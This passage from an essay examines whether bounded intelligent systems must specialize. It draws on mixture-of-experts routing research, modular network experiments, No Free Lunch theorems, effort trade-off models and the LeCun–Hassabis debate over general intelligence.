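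Here, competition was clearly not enough to divide the labor. Li's learners do specialize, partly because winning in one regime gives them no advantage in another. An expert in a language model probably does gain one, because practice on almost any text helps with other text. An expert that gets ahead early on one kind of input can therefore get ahead on the rest.

The penalties discourage crowding, as in a congestion game or fitness sharing, except that here engineers impose them. They don't specify what each expert should learn. Shazeer and colleagues considered another penalty to make the router's choices more varied, but found that the experts diverged without it. In their models, competition produced specialists once the penalties prevented a monopoly.

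Modern experts also compete less than those of 1991. The router chooses a few experts for each word, but the layer then adds up their weighted outputs, and the training error is measured on the sum. Experts still compete to be chosen, but those chosen for the same word cooperate in much the way that Jacobs and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Balanced over which texts?

A balanced load doesn't guarantee specialization. A router that picked experts at random would balance the load, but it would train every expert on the same mix of text. Penalizing imbalance can even prevent specialization, depending on which texts the penalty covers.

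A common penalty, described by Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, is

N × Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of words that go to expert *i*, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. Suppose that two of four experts handle all the computer code, the other two handle all the legal text, and each word goes to one expert. Over equal amounts of code and law, each expert has f = P = 0.25, so the penalty is 1, as low as it would be for a perfectly even split. Over a batch that contains only code, two experts have f = P = 0.5 and the others have 0, so the penalty is 2.

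The router can bring the penalty back to 1 in that batch only by sending a quarter of the code to each expert. If it does the same with law, all four experts handle the same mixture, and D, the measure of division of labor, falls from log 2 to 0.

Training runs on many chips at once, and each chip often holds only a few texts from a single domain. Standard software calculated the penalty for uneven use of the experts separately on each chip, but Qiu and colleagues calculated it over the texts on all the chips. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, this reduced perplexity from 8.17 to 8.04 and raised the score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 41.6 to 43.5 percent. The experts developed clear preferences for math or code only with the wider calculation.

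The improvement came from the variety of the texts used to estimate each expert's load, not from the number of words. Qiu and colleagues tested this by calculating the penalty on a random sample that was as small as one chip's batch but came from all the chips, and perplexity was again 8.04.

### What experts in language models do

Experts in current models differ from one another, but their specialties seldom match subjects such as law or biology. Early reports disagreed about this. The 2024 report on the language model Mixtral found little specialization by topic but some by syntax, while reports on OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE from the same year described experts that favored particular domains.

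Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues blame balancing over small batches for the lack of topic specialists in models such as Mixtral. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suspect that Mixtral's experts started as copies of one trained network. How often the router decides also matters. According to the survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a router that decides once per text tends to sort experts by topic, while one that decides for each token (a word or piece of a word) produces finer specialties, often tied to parts of speech.

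In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that most experts perform narrow tasks. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it contributed most to the model's internal state, and had a language model describe the expert's task in one sentence. Another run of the language model then used the description to guess which new passages had activated the expert. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1. One expert completed the endings of chemical names, one closed brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), one handled patent and legal citations, and one specialized in the administrative geography of Iran.

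They also wrote sentences designed to activate particular experts. The targeted expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. For sentences written for other experts, the router left that expert out 80 percent of the time.

Herbst and colleagues tested whether the specialties were broad or narrow by grouping the model's vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measuring how far each expert's output departed from the average for its layer. In late layers, experts looked much more specialized with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Part of that gap comes from the measure itself, because merging clusters tends to hide differences. The descriptions of the experts are also based on each one's most striking examples, which may represent only a small part of what it does.

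Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, looked at a wider range of each expert's work and found less thematic unity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They then sorted the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. They would fall into one cluster if they all shared a theme, and about 16.6 if they were random.

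So an expert might handle many small, largely unrelated topics. Lasy and colleagues suggest that this is efficient, because topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Balancing over small batches would have a similar effect by spreading each subject over many experts. But requiring a subject specialist's features to fall in one cluster is a strict standard. With 50 clusters, an expert on medicine could easily have features in several, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery.

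These results don't necessarily conflict, even though both teams studied OLMoE. An expert's most noticeable function could be closing brackets, but it could also have ten unrelated functions that are harder to notice.

Some experts may be generalists. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions in MMLU into nine subject areas and found a "standing committee" of two to five experts per layer that ranked near the top in almost all of them. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5 percent of the routing weight. The committees tended to handle question words and common words such as "the" and "in", while technical terms went to a changing set of other experts.

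Disabling the committee in a single layer cut the share of correct answers from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent. Those experts clearly matter, but Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with disabling other experts. They also normally recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. If the questions ended the same way, that alone would make the same experts appear in every subject. It would also explain how a few experts could dominate in models whose training encourages an even load.

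Even when experts differ, the differences may not follow the content of a text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition math problems and ran them through three mixtures of experts. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60 percent of their most-used experts, about the same share as solutions to different problems by the same model. Changing which model wrote a solution therefore affected the routing about as much as changing the problem.

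All of those texts were about math, so the result doesn't rule out differences between subjects. In another test, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that math texts and general web texts tended to go to different experts. They explain both results by how routers work. A router multiplies the model's internal state by a fixed table of numbers, so inputs with similar internal states go to similar experts. On this account, the specialties depend on how the whole model represents text, and competition among the experts is at most part of the explanation.

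### Separate modules without separate functions

Language models are too complicated for researchers to tell which conditions make their parts specialize. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) used a much smaller system with two modules, each a network of densely connected artificial neurons. Béna and Goodman could vary the number of neurons, the number of connections between the modules, and the input each module received.

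The task used two handwritten digits. If both were odd or both were even, the system had to name one of them, and otherwise it had to name the other. When each module sees one digit, the work divides naturally, because each module can recognize its own digit and send the other only a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

Béna and Goodman measured specialization by training a separate network to read each digit from the activity of one module. Chance accuracy is 10 percent, so they rescaled the scores to make chance 0 and perfect accuracy 1. Suppose the networks can read the first digit from the first module with 95 percent accuracy and the second digit with 55 percent. The rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.50, a difference of 0.44. If the second module is the mirror image of the first, the whole system's specialization is also 0.44. It would be 1 if the networks could read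 each digit perfectly from its own module and only at chance from the other.

Béna and Goodman got similar results with two more measures. For the first, they switched off a module and recorded which digit became harder to identify. For the second, they held one digit constant, varied the other, and checked how similar the module's activity remained.

They compared specialization with a standard measure of how separate the modules' wiring is,

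Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

where p is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually exist. Q runs from 0 when every connection exists to 0.5 when none does. Even when Q was above 0.4, which counts as very modular, the modules specialized only weakly. At that level, two modules of 25 neurons can still have almost 70 connections in each direction, far more than they need to exchange one bit. Specialization rose sharply only when nearly all the connections were gone.

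Having few neurons mattered most when both modules saw both digits. In that case, the modules specialized only if each was too small to recognize both digits by itself. They also did not specialize when the two digits were usually the same, because recognizing one was then usually enough to identify the other.

The modules specialized less when they competed, with each proposing an answer and the more confident one deciding for the system, than when both fed a shared output. This was often because one module learned to recognize both digits and made most of the decisions. Béna and Goodman point out that one module deciding while the other supplies information is also a kind of division of labor, but their measures don't detect it.

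A module's specialty could even change while it worked on a single example. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to represent it. When the second appeared, each module switched to representing its own digit. If the modules had many connections between them, this difference then faded as they exchanged information. Like the cichlids, a module can therefore look like a specialist or a generalist depending on when one measures it.

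These experiments show that separate modules and a divisible task are not enough to produce specialization, though with only two modules and one kind of task, they can't establish what happens in brains or large models. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports a similar result for a memory task with two independent parts. Its networks used the same neurons for both parts unless training included an extra term that minimized the mutual information between two groups of neurons.

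### Specialists inside a general model

Goldfeder and colleagues cite mixtures of experts in support of LeCun's side of the dispute. They argue that these models seem general but "achieve their best performance through internal specialization." On this reading, a seemingly general model is a collection of specialists, and its design is evidence that one set of parameters can't serve every purpose well.

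The same facts also fit the opposite reading, that specialized parts make a general whole. An expert that closes brackets can't write a sentence by itself, but the model that contains it can write about law, chemistry and Iran. Whether a model is general depends on the range of the whole model, which can be broad even when its parts are narrow.

In an experiment by Shazeer and colleagues, a single translation model without experts, trained on 12 language pairs, did somewhat worse than 12 separate models of the same size, each trained on one pair. A single model with experts beat the separate models on 8 of the 12 pairs, with about half as much computation per step. LeCun's side can point out that training on many pairs hurt performance until the model had specialized parts, and the other side that one broad system beat most of the single-pair models on the pairs they were trained for. The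 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialization, because the model with experts had 8.7 billion parameters, while the 12 separate models had 3.3 billion in total.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect an AI that does both protein folding and laundry to be worse at protein folding than a specialist, unless it "internally recovers specialization", for example through routing. But that exception covers the dominant design for large language models. If a model with a router counts as specialized, then someone can embrace specialization and still build one system that does everything.

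## Must a system with limited resources specialize?

Li's claim that specialization is universal among bounded intelligent systems assumes only that the systems have limits. Goldfeder and colleagues are more careful, expecting specialization when resources are limited, objectives compete and the environment rewards performance on a small set of tasks. The extra conditions matter because all physical systems have limits. If limits alone made a system specialized, the word would apply to all of them, and we couldn't use it to distinguish a chess program from a person.

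Four arguments are meant to show that limited resources force a system to specialize. They are based on a theorem about learning, the number of possible tasks, trade-offs between tasks, and the resources needed to process information.

### One unseen mushroom

Suppose a learner has to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. It has seen that both small and large red mushrooms are poisonous and that small brown ones are edible, but it has never seen a large brown one. A sensible learner might decide that color matters and predict that large brown mushrooms are edible, while a contrary learner predicts that they are poisonous.

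Two possible worlds fit everything the learners have seen, one in which large brown mushrooms are edible and one in which they aren't. Each learner is right in one of them, so if the two worlds are equally likely, each learner does no better than a coin toss.

The same is true with more unseen cases. Ten unseen kinds of mushroom allow 1,024 possible sets of labels, and any ten predictions get exactly five right on average across those sets. In 1996, David Wolpert proved the general result that every learner gets 50 percent of unseen cases right, averaged evenly over all possible yes-or-no problems. This is one of several No Free Lunch theorems, including a similar one for search methods that Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

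Goldfeder and colleagues use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that an AI able to do literally anything isn't feasible, and that a learner performs well only by making assumptions about the problems it will face. They are right about assumptions, but this doesn't favor specialists. A specialist also averages 50 percent over all possible problems, because its gains on the problems it specializes in are offset by losses on the others. A learner has to suit some set of problems, but the theorem doesn't limit how varied that set can be.

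According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepts that any practical, finite system must specialize to some degree around the problems it is learning. He and LeCun therefore agree about the theorem but disagree about whether a system suited to a very wide set of problems should be called general.

### Why real problems are not average problems

The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, and nearly all possible problems are noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints some data. A short program can print a thousand zeros, but the shortest program that prints a typical record of a thousand coin tosses is about as long as the record itself.

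There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so hardly any long strings have short descriptions. If every string of a given length is equally likely, the chance that a program at least *k* bits shorter can print it is at most 2^(1−*k*). When *k* is 21, this is less than one in a million. Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove their own No Free Lunch theorem. Under this theorem, if labels are random and there are enough of them, no model of limited size can fit them much better than guessing would.

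Real labels differ from random ones, and we can show this by compressing them with a trained neural network. If a model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, each yes-or-no label takes about 0.15 bits to record instead of 1, so 10,000 labels take about 1,500 bits, plus the bits that describe the model. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of most of the tables they tried, and of CIFAR-10 and another standard image collection. This would be practically impossible if the labels were random.

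Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a learner built for one domain could work in another. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on web pages, rearranged each row into an image, and gave the images to networks designed for vision. Neighboring pixels in these images were unrelated. The networks still favored the correct labels over random ones, and a mathematical guarantee based on the simplicity of their solutions accounted for most of their accuracy. They conclude that very different subjects share a kind of simplicity that neural networks are already biased toward.

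Combining specialists can also produce a broad learner. A program could train several specialized methods on part of the data, test them on the rest and keep the best one. That program is itself a single learner, and Goldblum and colleagues found that having many methods to choose from reduced its accuracy only a little.

This is a good reply to the claim that No Free Lunch rules out broad learners, but it doesn't show that a broad learner can match the best specialist in each domain. A vision network can predict flight delays much better than chance and still be less accurate than another method.

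Another version of the theorem, which Goldblum and colleagues take from a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, does not use averaging. Every learner has some problem on which it will probably do badly and another learner would do perfectly. So no learner is best at everything, but the problem on which a learner does badly may never come up in practice.

### Counting the tasks a brain can't do

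LeCun has a different mathematical argument. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that people are general only over the problems they can imagine, and that there are many they can't imagine. He had already given what he called a "quasi-mathematical demonstration" of this in the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a clip from an earlier interview.

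About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. Suppose each fiber is either on or off. There are then 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and a visual task such as spotting a cat amounts to answering yes or no to each pattern. Since every pattern can have either answer, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. (In the clip, LeCun gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of tasks, but that is the number of patterns.)

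In December 2025, LeCun compared the number of possible visual tasks with the number of ways a brain could be configured. If a brain has 10^14 connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, the whole brain takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so it has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) configurations. If each configuration performs one visual task, the brain can perform only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible tasks.

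The same argument works with three fibers. They have 8 patterns, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible tasks. A device with five on-off switches has 32 settings and can perform at most 32 of those tasks, or one in eight. With a fourth fiber, there are 65,536 tasks, and the same device can perform at most one in 2,048.

The counting is right, but it applies to every finite device. A device that could perform every possible task would need one bit of settings for each input pattern. With 3.2 × 10^15 bits, a brain could do this for an optic nerve of 51 fibers. Doubling the size of the brain would add only one fiber. A computer storing one bit in each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could handle 265 fibers. By this measure, a person and a thermostat are about equally specialized, because both can perform almost none of the possible tasks.

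The count also doesn't show which tasks a device can do. Suppose two devices each have three input fibers and four switches, so that each can perform 16 of the 256 tasks. One can perform any task whose answer depends only on the first two fibers, and the other can perform any task whose answer depends only on how many of the three fibers are on. Which device seems more general depends on the tasks that come up.

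Nearly all the tasks that a brain can't do are ones nobody could state, because a typical one has no description much shorter than the full list of its 2^1,000,000 answers. Suppose we count only the tasks that someone could define in a 1,000-page book. At 3,000 characters per page and 8 bits per character, the book holds 24 million bits, so there are at most 2^24,000,000 such tasks, far fewer than the brain's possible settings. Counting therefore can't rule out a brain that can do all of them, although it doesn't show that human brains can.

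LeCun answers that we don't notice the missing tasks because we can't think of them. His example is a container of gas. People can measure its temperature and pressure, but these contain far less information than the position and motion of every molecule. LeCun suggests that the molecules might move in a highly structured way that humans aren't wired to perceive. If so, this would be a real gap in human ability, because the motion wouldn't be just noise. But this is speculation, and the count provides no evidence for it.

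### A scrambled optic nerve

LeCun makes a better argument in the same clip. He imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibers in a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but signals from adjacent points in the world would arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mainly to their neighbors. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other children.

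This thought experiment, unlike the count, identifies a specific task that humans would probably do badly. Someone could also state the task, because writing down the order of a million scrambled fibers takes about 18.5 million bits, which would fit in the 1,000-page book. A learner without a preference for nearby connections would do equally well with the normal order or the scrambled one. The human visual system appears to trade that flexibility for the ability to learn ordinary vision quickly.

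LeCun offers no data on how much worse the child would see. The vision networks that Goldblum and colleagues tested have the same preference for nearby connections, yet they learned from tables in which proximity carried no information. A built-in preference can make some tasks harder without making them impossible.

### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spends its finite energy on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because each task would then get almost nothing. This assumes that energy spent on one task doesn't improve performance on the others, and it leaves open how quickly performance falls as effort is divided.

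Suppose a learner has one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and that putting an amount *e* into a task gives a performance of *e*^*a*. When *a* is below 1, the first hours of practice help the most, as when someone learns enough of a language to order a meal. When *a* is above 1, practice helps mainly after a lot of it has accumulated. A specialist puts all its effort into one task, scoring 1 there and 0 on the other, while an even splitter puts half into each.

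| *a* | Specialist's total | Splitter's score on each task | Splitter's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both learners have the same limit, but splitting is better in the first row and worse in the last. With 100 tasks, a splitter's score on each falls to 0.1 if *a* is 0.5, but its total rises to 10. If *a* is 2, it scores 0.0001 on each task and only 0.01 in total. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that performance on each task approaches zero as tasks are added, but whether the learner accomplishes less overall depends on *a*.

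Competition can favor specialists even when splitting accomplishes more. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and each task has a prize of 1 that goes only to the best performer. A splitter that faces one specialist on each task loses both contests, by 0.71 to 1, and earns nothing despite accomplishing more in total than either specialist.

This depends on every task having a specialist. If the splitter's only rival specializes in the first task, the splitter easily wins the second, and the two learners earn the same.

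It also depends on the winner taking the whole prize. If competitors instead share each prize in proportion to their performance, the splitter gets 0.41 of each prize and earns 0.83 in total, while each specialist earns 0.59. Li suspected that milder competition would let learners hedge across niches, and in this example it does. But if *a* is 2, each specialist earns more even under this rule, 0.80 against the splitter's 0.40.

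### When tasks help or harm each other

The table leaves out any effect that practice on one task has on the other. For example, studying Spanish makes Italian easier to learn, while switching between left-hand and right-hand traffic can make a driver worse at both. Researchers call these effects positive and negative transfer, respectively.

Goldfeder and colleagues concede that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, but they emphasize negative transfer, which can happen when tasks compete for space in a network or require opposite changes to it. If one task requires a higher value for a parameter and another requires a lower one, training on both can leave the parameter at a value in between that works well for neither task.

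Enough transfer between the tasks changes the outcome of the example. Suppose *a* is still 0.5, but a learner's score on a task is now the square root of its effort there plus *c* times the square root of its effort on the other task, where *c* represents transfer. A specialist still scores 1 on its own task. An even splitter scores 0.71 × (1 + *c*) on both, so it beats each specialist at the specialist's own task if *c* is above 0.41. It scores 1.06 on each task if *c* is 0.5, but only 0.57 if transfer is negative, with *c* at −0.2.

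But a specialist can benefit from transfer as well. When *c* is 0.5, the best way to win the first task is to spend 80 percent of one's effort on it and 20 percent on the other, which gives a score of 1.12 and beats the even splitter. Two learners that lean toward different tasks in this way would win both prizes, although their specialization index would be only 0.28. Positive transfer therefore reduces how much a learner should specialize, but an even split becomes the best way to win either task only when *c* reaches 1, where practice on one task helps the other as much as direct practice does.

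Whether transfer is positive or negative in a real system is an empirical question. The translation experiment by Shazeer and colleagues suggests that the answer can depend on the model's size and design.

Goldfeder and colleagues' best-known example is AlphaFold, an AI system that became far more accurate than its predecessors by concentrating on protein structure. This is good evidence that a narrow focus can work very well, but it doesn't show what a broad system with the same resources, also trained on proteins, would have achieved.

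They also distinguish focusing on a domain from knowing about it. As computing power grows, engineers may need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but Goldfeder and colleagues expect the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. This prediction would fail if learning about other subjects helped the system with proteins.

### Generalists in nature

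Goldfeder and colleagues also draw support from ecology, citing biologists who argue that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Natural selection then tends to favor organisms closely matched to local conditions. Goldfeder and colleagues see the same process in markets, where companies that perform too poorly disappear.

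The winner-take-all example works best when conditions stay the same. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common. A specialist population doubles in wet years and shrinks to 30 percent of its size in dry ones, while a generalist population grows by 10 percent every year. The specialist has the higher average growth factor, 1.15 against 1.10. But after one wet year and one dry year, the specialist population is at 60 percent of its original size and the generalist population is at 121 percent. Growth multiplies from year to year, so one very bad year can cancel several good ones.

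The outcome also depends on how often conditions change compared with how long a learner can survive without a reward. Li's learners can wait forever for their favorite regime, but a trading company that made money only in rising markets might not survive a long decline.

### When a team needs different members

Trade-offs can also be studied at the level of a team, where members cooperate and the question is whether they should all do the same thing. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, answer it for teams that divide their effort among several tasks. Each member has one unit of effort. One rule turns the members' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another rule combines the task scores into the team's reward:

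R = U(T₁(a₁), …, T_M(a_M)),

where a_j lists each member's effort on task *j*, T_j gives the score for that task, and U combines the scores for all M tasks. Amir and colleagues define the gain from diversity as the best reward a team can get when its members may differ, minus the best it can get when they must all divide their effort in the same way.

The gain from diversity depends on how a task's score changes when the same total effort is spread less evenly over the team's members. Amir and colleagues prove that diversity brings no gain if spreading effort less evenly never raises the score. If doing so always raises the score, and the team's reward rises with every task's score, diversity brings a gain unless the best plan for identical members is to put everyone on a single task.

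Summing the members' values of *e*^*a* gives an example of each case. The team has two members and two tasks, and its reward is the lower of the two task scores.

| *a* | Both members split evenly | One specialist per task | Gain from diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

If the team's reward is instead the sum of the task scores and *a* is 2, two specialists earn 2 whether they work on different tasks or the same one. Each member should specialize, but they don't need to specialize in different tasks.

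Diversity can improve a team's performance even if effort has no increasing returns. Suppose performance equals effort and only the best member on each task counts, as when a search party needs one person to find each missing object. With four tasks and at least four members, a team whose members all split their effort evenly scores 0.25 on every task. If each task has its own specialist, the team scores 1 on every task. For M tasks, the gain from diversity is (M − 1)/M, whether the reward is the average task score or the lowest. If the reward is the highest task score, the gain is zero, because everyone can work on the same task.

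Amir and colleagues checked these predictions with four simulated agents that learned by trial and error to divide their effort among four tasks. After 12 million steps, the gains matched the formulas. The theory also correctly predicted which rewards would favor different behavior in a navigation game and in a game of tag with two chasers and two runners. The researchers then let a program adjust the reward in the navigation game to make diversity as valuable as possible. The program did not have the theory built in, but it arrived at the kind of reward that the theory predicts would do this.

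These teams cooperate, so the results show when differences are useful but not whether competition would produce them. The experiments also show that agents can behave differently without being different learners. When Amir and colleagues let agents with identical neural networks sense one another, the agents could take on different roles, and giving each agent its own network no longer had an advantage. The same skills were enough for every role, as long as each agent could tell which role was free.

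### Paying for information

The remaining argument concerns a limit on information, rather than the limit on effort in the examples so far. In a model that Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun helped develop, a decision-maker incurs a penalty for every bit of information it uses to adapt its action to the situation. Hihn, Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems*, argue that such limits "enforce an efficient division of labor."

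A single decision-maker in this model chooses its behavior to maximize

E[U(x, y)] − (1/β) I(X; Y).

U(x, y) is the value of taking action *y* in situation *x*, and E means the average. I(X; Y) is the mutual information between situations and actions, which measures how much the situation tells you about the action. It is the same as D, the measure of division of labor, but applied to situations and actions instead of learners and regimes. β (beta) sets the penalty for using information, which is 1/β per bit. When β is very high, the penalty is almost zero and the decision-maker always takes the best action. When β is close to 0, it acts out of habit.

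Suppose four market regimes are equally common and each requires a different action. A decision-maker who always acts correctly needs 2 bits of information to tell the regimes apart. One who always takes the same action needs 0 bits and is right a quarter of the time. If a right action is worth 1 and each bit subtracts 0.1, always acting correctly scores 0.80 on average and always taking the same action scores 0.25. If each bit subtracts 0.5, always acting correctly scores 0, so always taking the same action is better.

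Hihn and Braun (2020), in *Specialization in Hierarchical Learning Systems*, add a selector, which looks at the situation and chooses an expert. The expert then chooses the action. The system as a whole maximizes

E[U(x, y)] − (1/β₁) I(X; M) − (1/β₂) I(X; Y | M),

where M is the chosen expert. The middle term is the selector's cost, and the last term is the cost of the decisions the experts still have to make.

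This lets a group do what none of its members could do alone. Suppose no unit can handle more than 1 bit. A single expert can't tell four market regimes apart, but a selector can use 1 bit to send rising and falling markets to one expert and sideways and volatile markets to another. Each expert then uses 1 bit to choose between two actions, and the system always acts correctly.

During training, the selector favors experts that achieve high value using little information, and each expert learns from the situations it receives. Small early advantages grow, as they do in other mixtures of experts, but here this is partly because an expert needs less information once its default behavior fits those situations.

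Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, emphasize that although specialists work more efficiently because they deal with fewer tasks, they need other units to coordinate them. In the four-regime example, the units process 2 bits in total however they divide the work, so the best arrangement depends on which units need fewer resources to process each bit.

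| Arrangement | Selector's bits | Expert's bits | Cost at 0.10 per bit for both | Cost if the selector pays 0.01 | Cost if the expert pays 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert for all four regimes | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Two experts with two regimes each | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Four experts with one regime each | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

If selecting an expert and acting carry the same penalty per bit, the three arrangements have the same total penalty. Complete specialization has the lowest total only when selecting carries a smaller penalty per bit than acting, and if selecting carries a larger one, a single generalist has the lowest total. "Enforce" is therefore too strong a word for the effect of limited information in general, though it fits when no single unit can handle the whole task.

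Hihn and Braun penalized the selector less than the experts for each unit of information used. The selector's penalty was a twentieth of the experts' in an experiment that sorted data into clusters, and a tenth in another that controlled a pendulum. The experts were also very simple, since most could only draw straight lines or follow linear rules.

The system didn't always need many specialists. When the two classes formed two half-moons, one expert separated them reasonably well with a straight line, and adding more experts helped only slightly. When one class surrounded the other in a circle, a single expert did no better than chance, because no straight line separates the inside of a circle from the outside. Several experts could each handle part of the circle. When the data had four clusters and eight experts were available, the selector used only four experts.

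Hihn and Braun found that adding experts could make up for the weakness of each one only up to a point. Very limited experts could cover only small parts of a problem, which made it harder for the selector to choose the right one.

The system had to swing the two-jointed pendulum upright and keep it there by pushing left or right. No single linear rule can do this well. Five linear experts learned to do it by dividing into three roles: pushing left, pushing right and not pushing. They eventually performed as well as a single neural network trained on the same task. That network also had limited resources, but it could control the pendulum without dividing the job because it could represent nonlinear rules.

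## Are humans general because a brain can in principle compute anything?

Hassabis argues that humans are general because a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The arguments from limited resources concern what a system can do with the amounts it has.

He was answering remarks that LeCun made on a podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (December 15, 2025). LeCun said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and its generality is an illusion. LeCun had already taken this position that February, in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He called human intelligence "quite specialized" and said that Meta therefore preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence".

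Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder quotes him as saying that a general system could in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He wrote that brains and AI foundation models are both "approximate Turing Machines".

LeCun answered, also on X, that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He granted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation. But he said people are horribly inefficient at the vast majority of computational problems, so they do badly at them when resources are limited. He compared this to a neural network with a single hidden layer, which can in theory approximate almost any function but usually needs an impractical number of units. He also gave the count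 of possible visual tasks described earlier.

### Chess as evidence for both sides

On the podcast, LeCun used chess as his example of human limits, saying "We suck." Playing well by brute force means searching a tree of possible moves, and people lack the speed and memory for it. If each position offers 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead produces 810,000 positions, and six moves ahead 729 million.

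Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since writing a program that plays much better than he does is no longer particularly difficult.

Carlsen may not play chess perfectly, since he has finite memory and limited time to choose each move. Hassabis thinks it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

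The two sides are measuring different things. Humans are not the best possible chess players, but that matters only if being general means being best at everything. The fact that an adult can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, although nothing in human evolution rewarded playing it, is evidence of a wide capacity.

But the invention of chess is weaker evidence than Hassabis suggests. People invent games that people can play, so we can't use human inventions to learn which tasks humans can't do. Chess also developed over centuries in several countries, so it is partly the achievement of a culture rather than of one brain.

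How good humans are at chess also depends on whether we count their tools. They are poor at it unaided but superb with the programs they wrote, which beat Carlsen. Whether we count tools also matters for LeCun's example of pens and paper.

### A machine that can imitate any other

In 1936, Alan Turing described a simple machine as a model of a clerk doing a calculation by hand. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of the machine's current state and the symbol in the current cell, and specifies what to write there, which way to move and which state to enter next.

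A machine that adds 1 to a binary number needs three rules, one each for a 1, a 0 and a blank. It starts at the right-hand end. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011, which is 11 in decimal, it changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1, leaving 1100, which is 12.

An ordinary Turing machine does only one task, but Turing showed that a single universal machine can imitate all the others. Its tape holds the other machine's rules and data. The universal machine finds the rule that applies, carries it out on the data, and repeats. Its own rules stay the same for every task, and only the contents of the tape change. Computers run different programs on the same hardware in much the same way.

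The universal machine's own table can be very small. One such machine has 15 states and two symbols, so it needs at most 30 rules. A person with a pencil could follow those rules and so carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough paper and time. The person wouldn't need to understand the computation.

### What "approximate" has to mean

Without paper, a brain is not a Turing machine, because its memory is finite. A device with ten bits of memory, for example, has 1,024 possible states. Suppose it reads a row of *a*'s followed by a row of *b*'s and has to say whether the rows are equally long. There are 1,025 numbers of *a*'s from 0 to 1,024, so at least two of them leave the device in the same state. It can't tell those two apart, so it will get at least one case wrong.

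A brain has vastly more states, but the same argument applies to it, and to any laptop. So "approximate" must mean roughly that a brain can carry out any computation that fits within its memory and lifespan. Lifespan is the more serious limit, because paper can extend memory but nothing comparable extends lifespan.

Someone who followed rules at one step per second, 16 hours a day for 60 years, would complete about 1.3 billion steps. A processor that takes three billion steps per second would complete them in less than half a second. A person would need about 8,600 such lifetimes to do an hour of that processor's work.

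Mistakes are another limit. A person who makes a mistake once in a thousand steps, on average, has only a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand steps without one. Goldfeder and colleagues use the same calculation to argue against language models that write one token at a time. If *e* is the chance of an error per token, the chance of writing *n* tokens without an error is (1 − *e*)^*n*.

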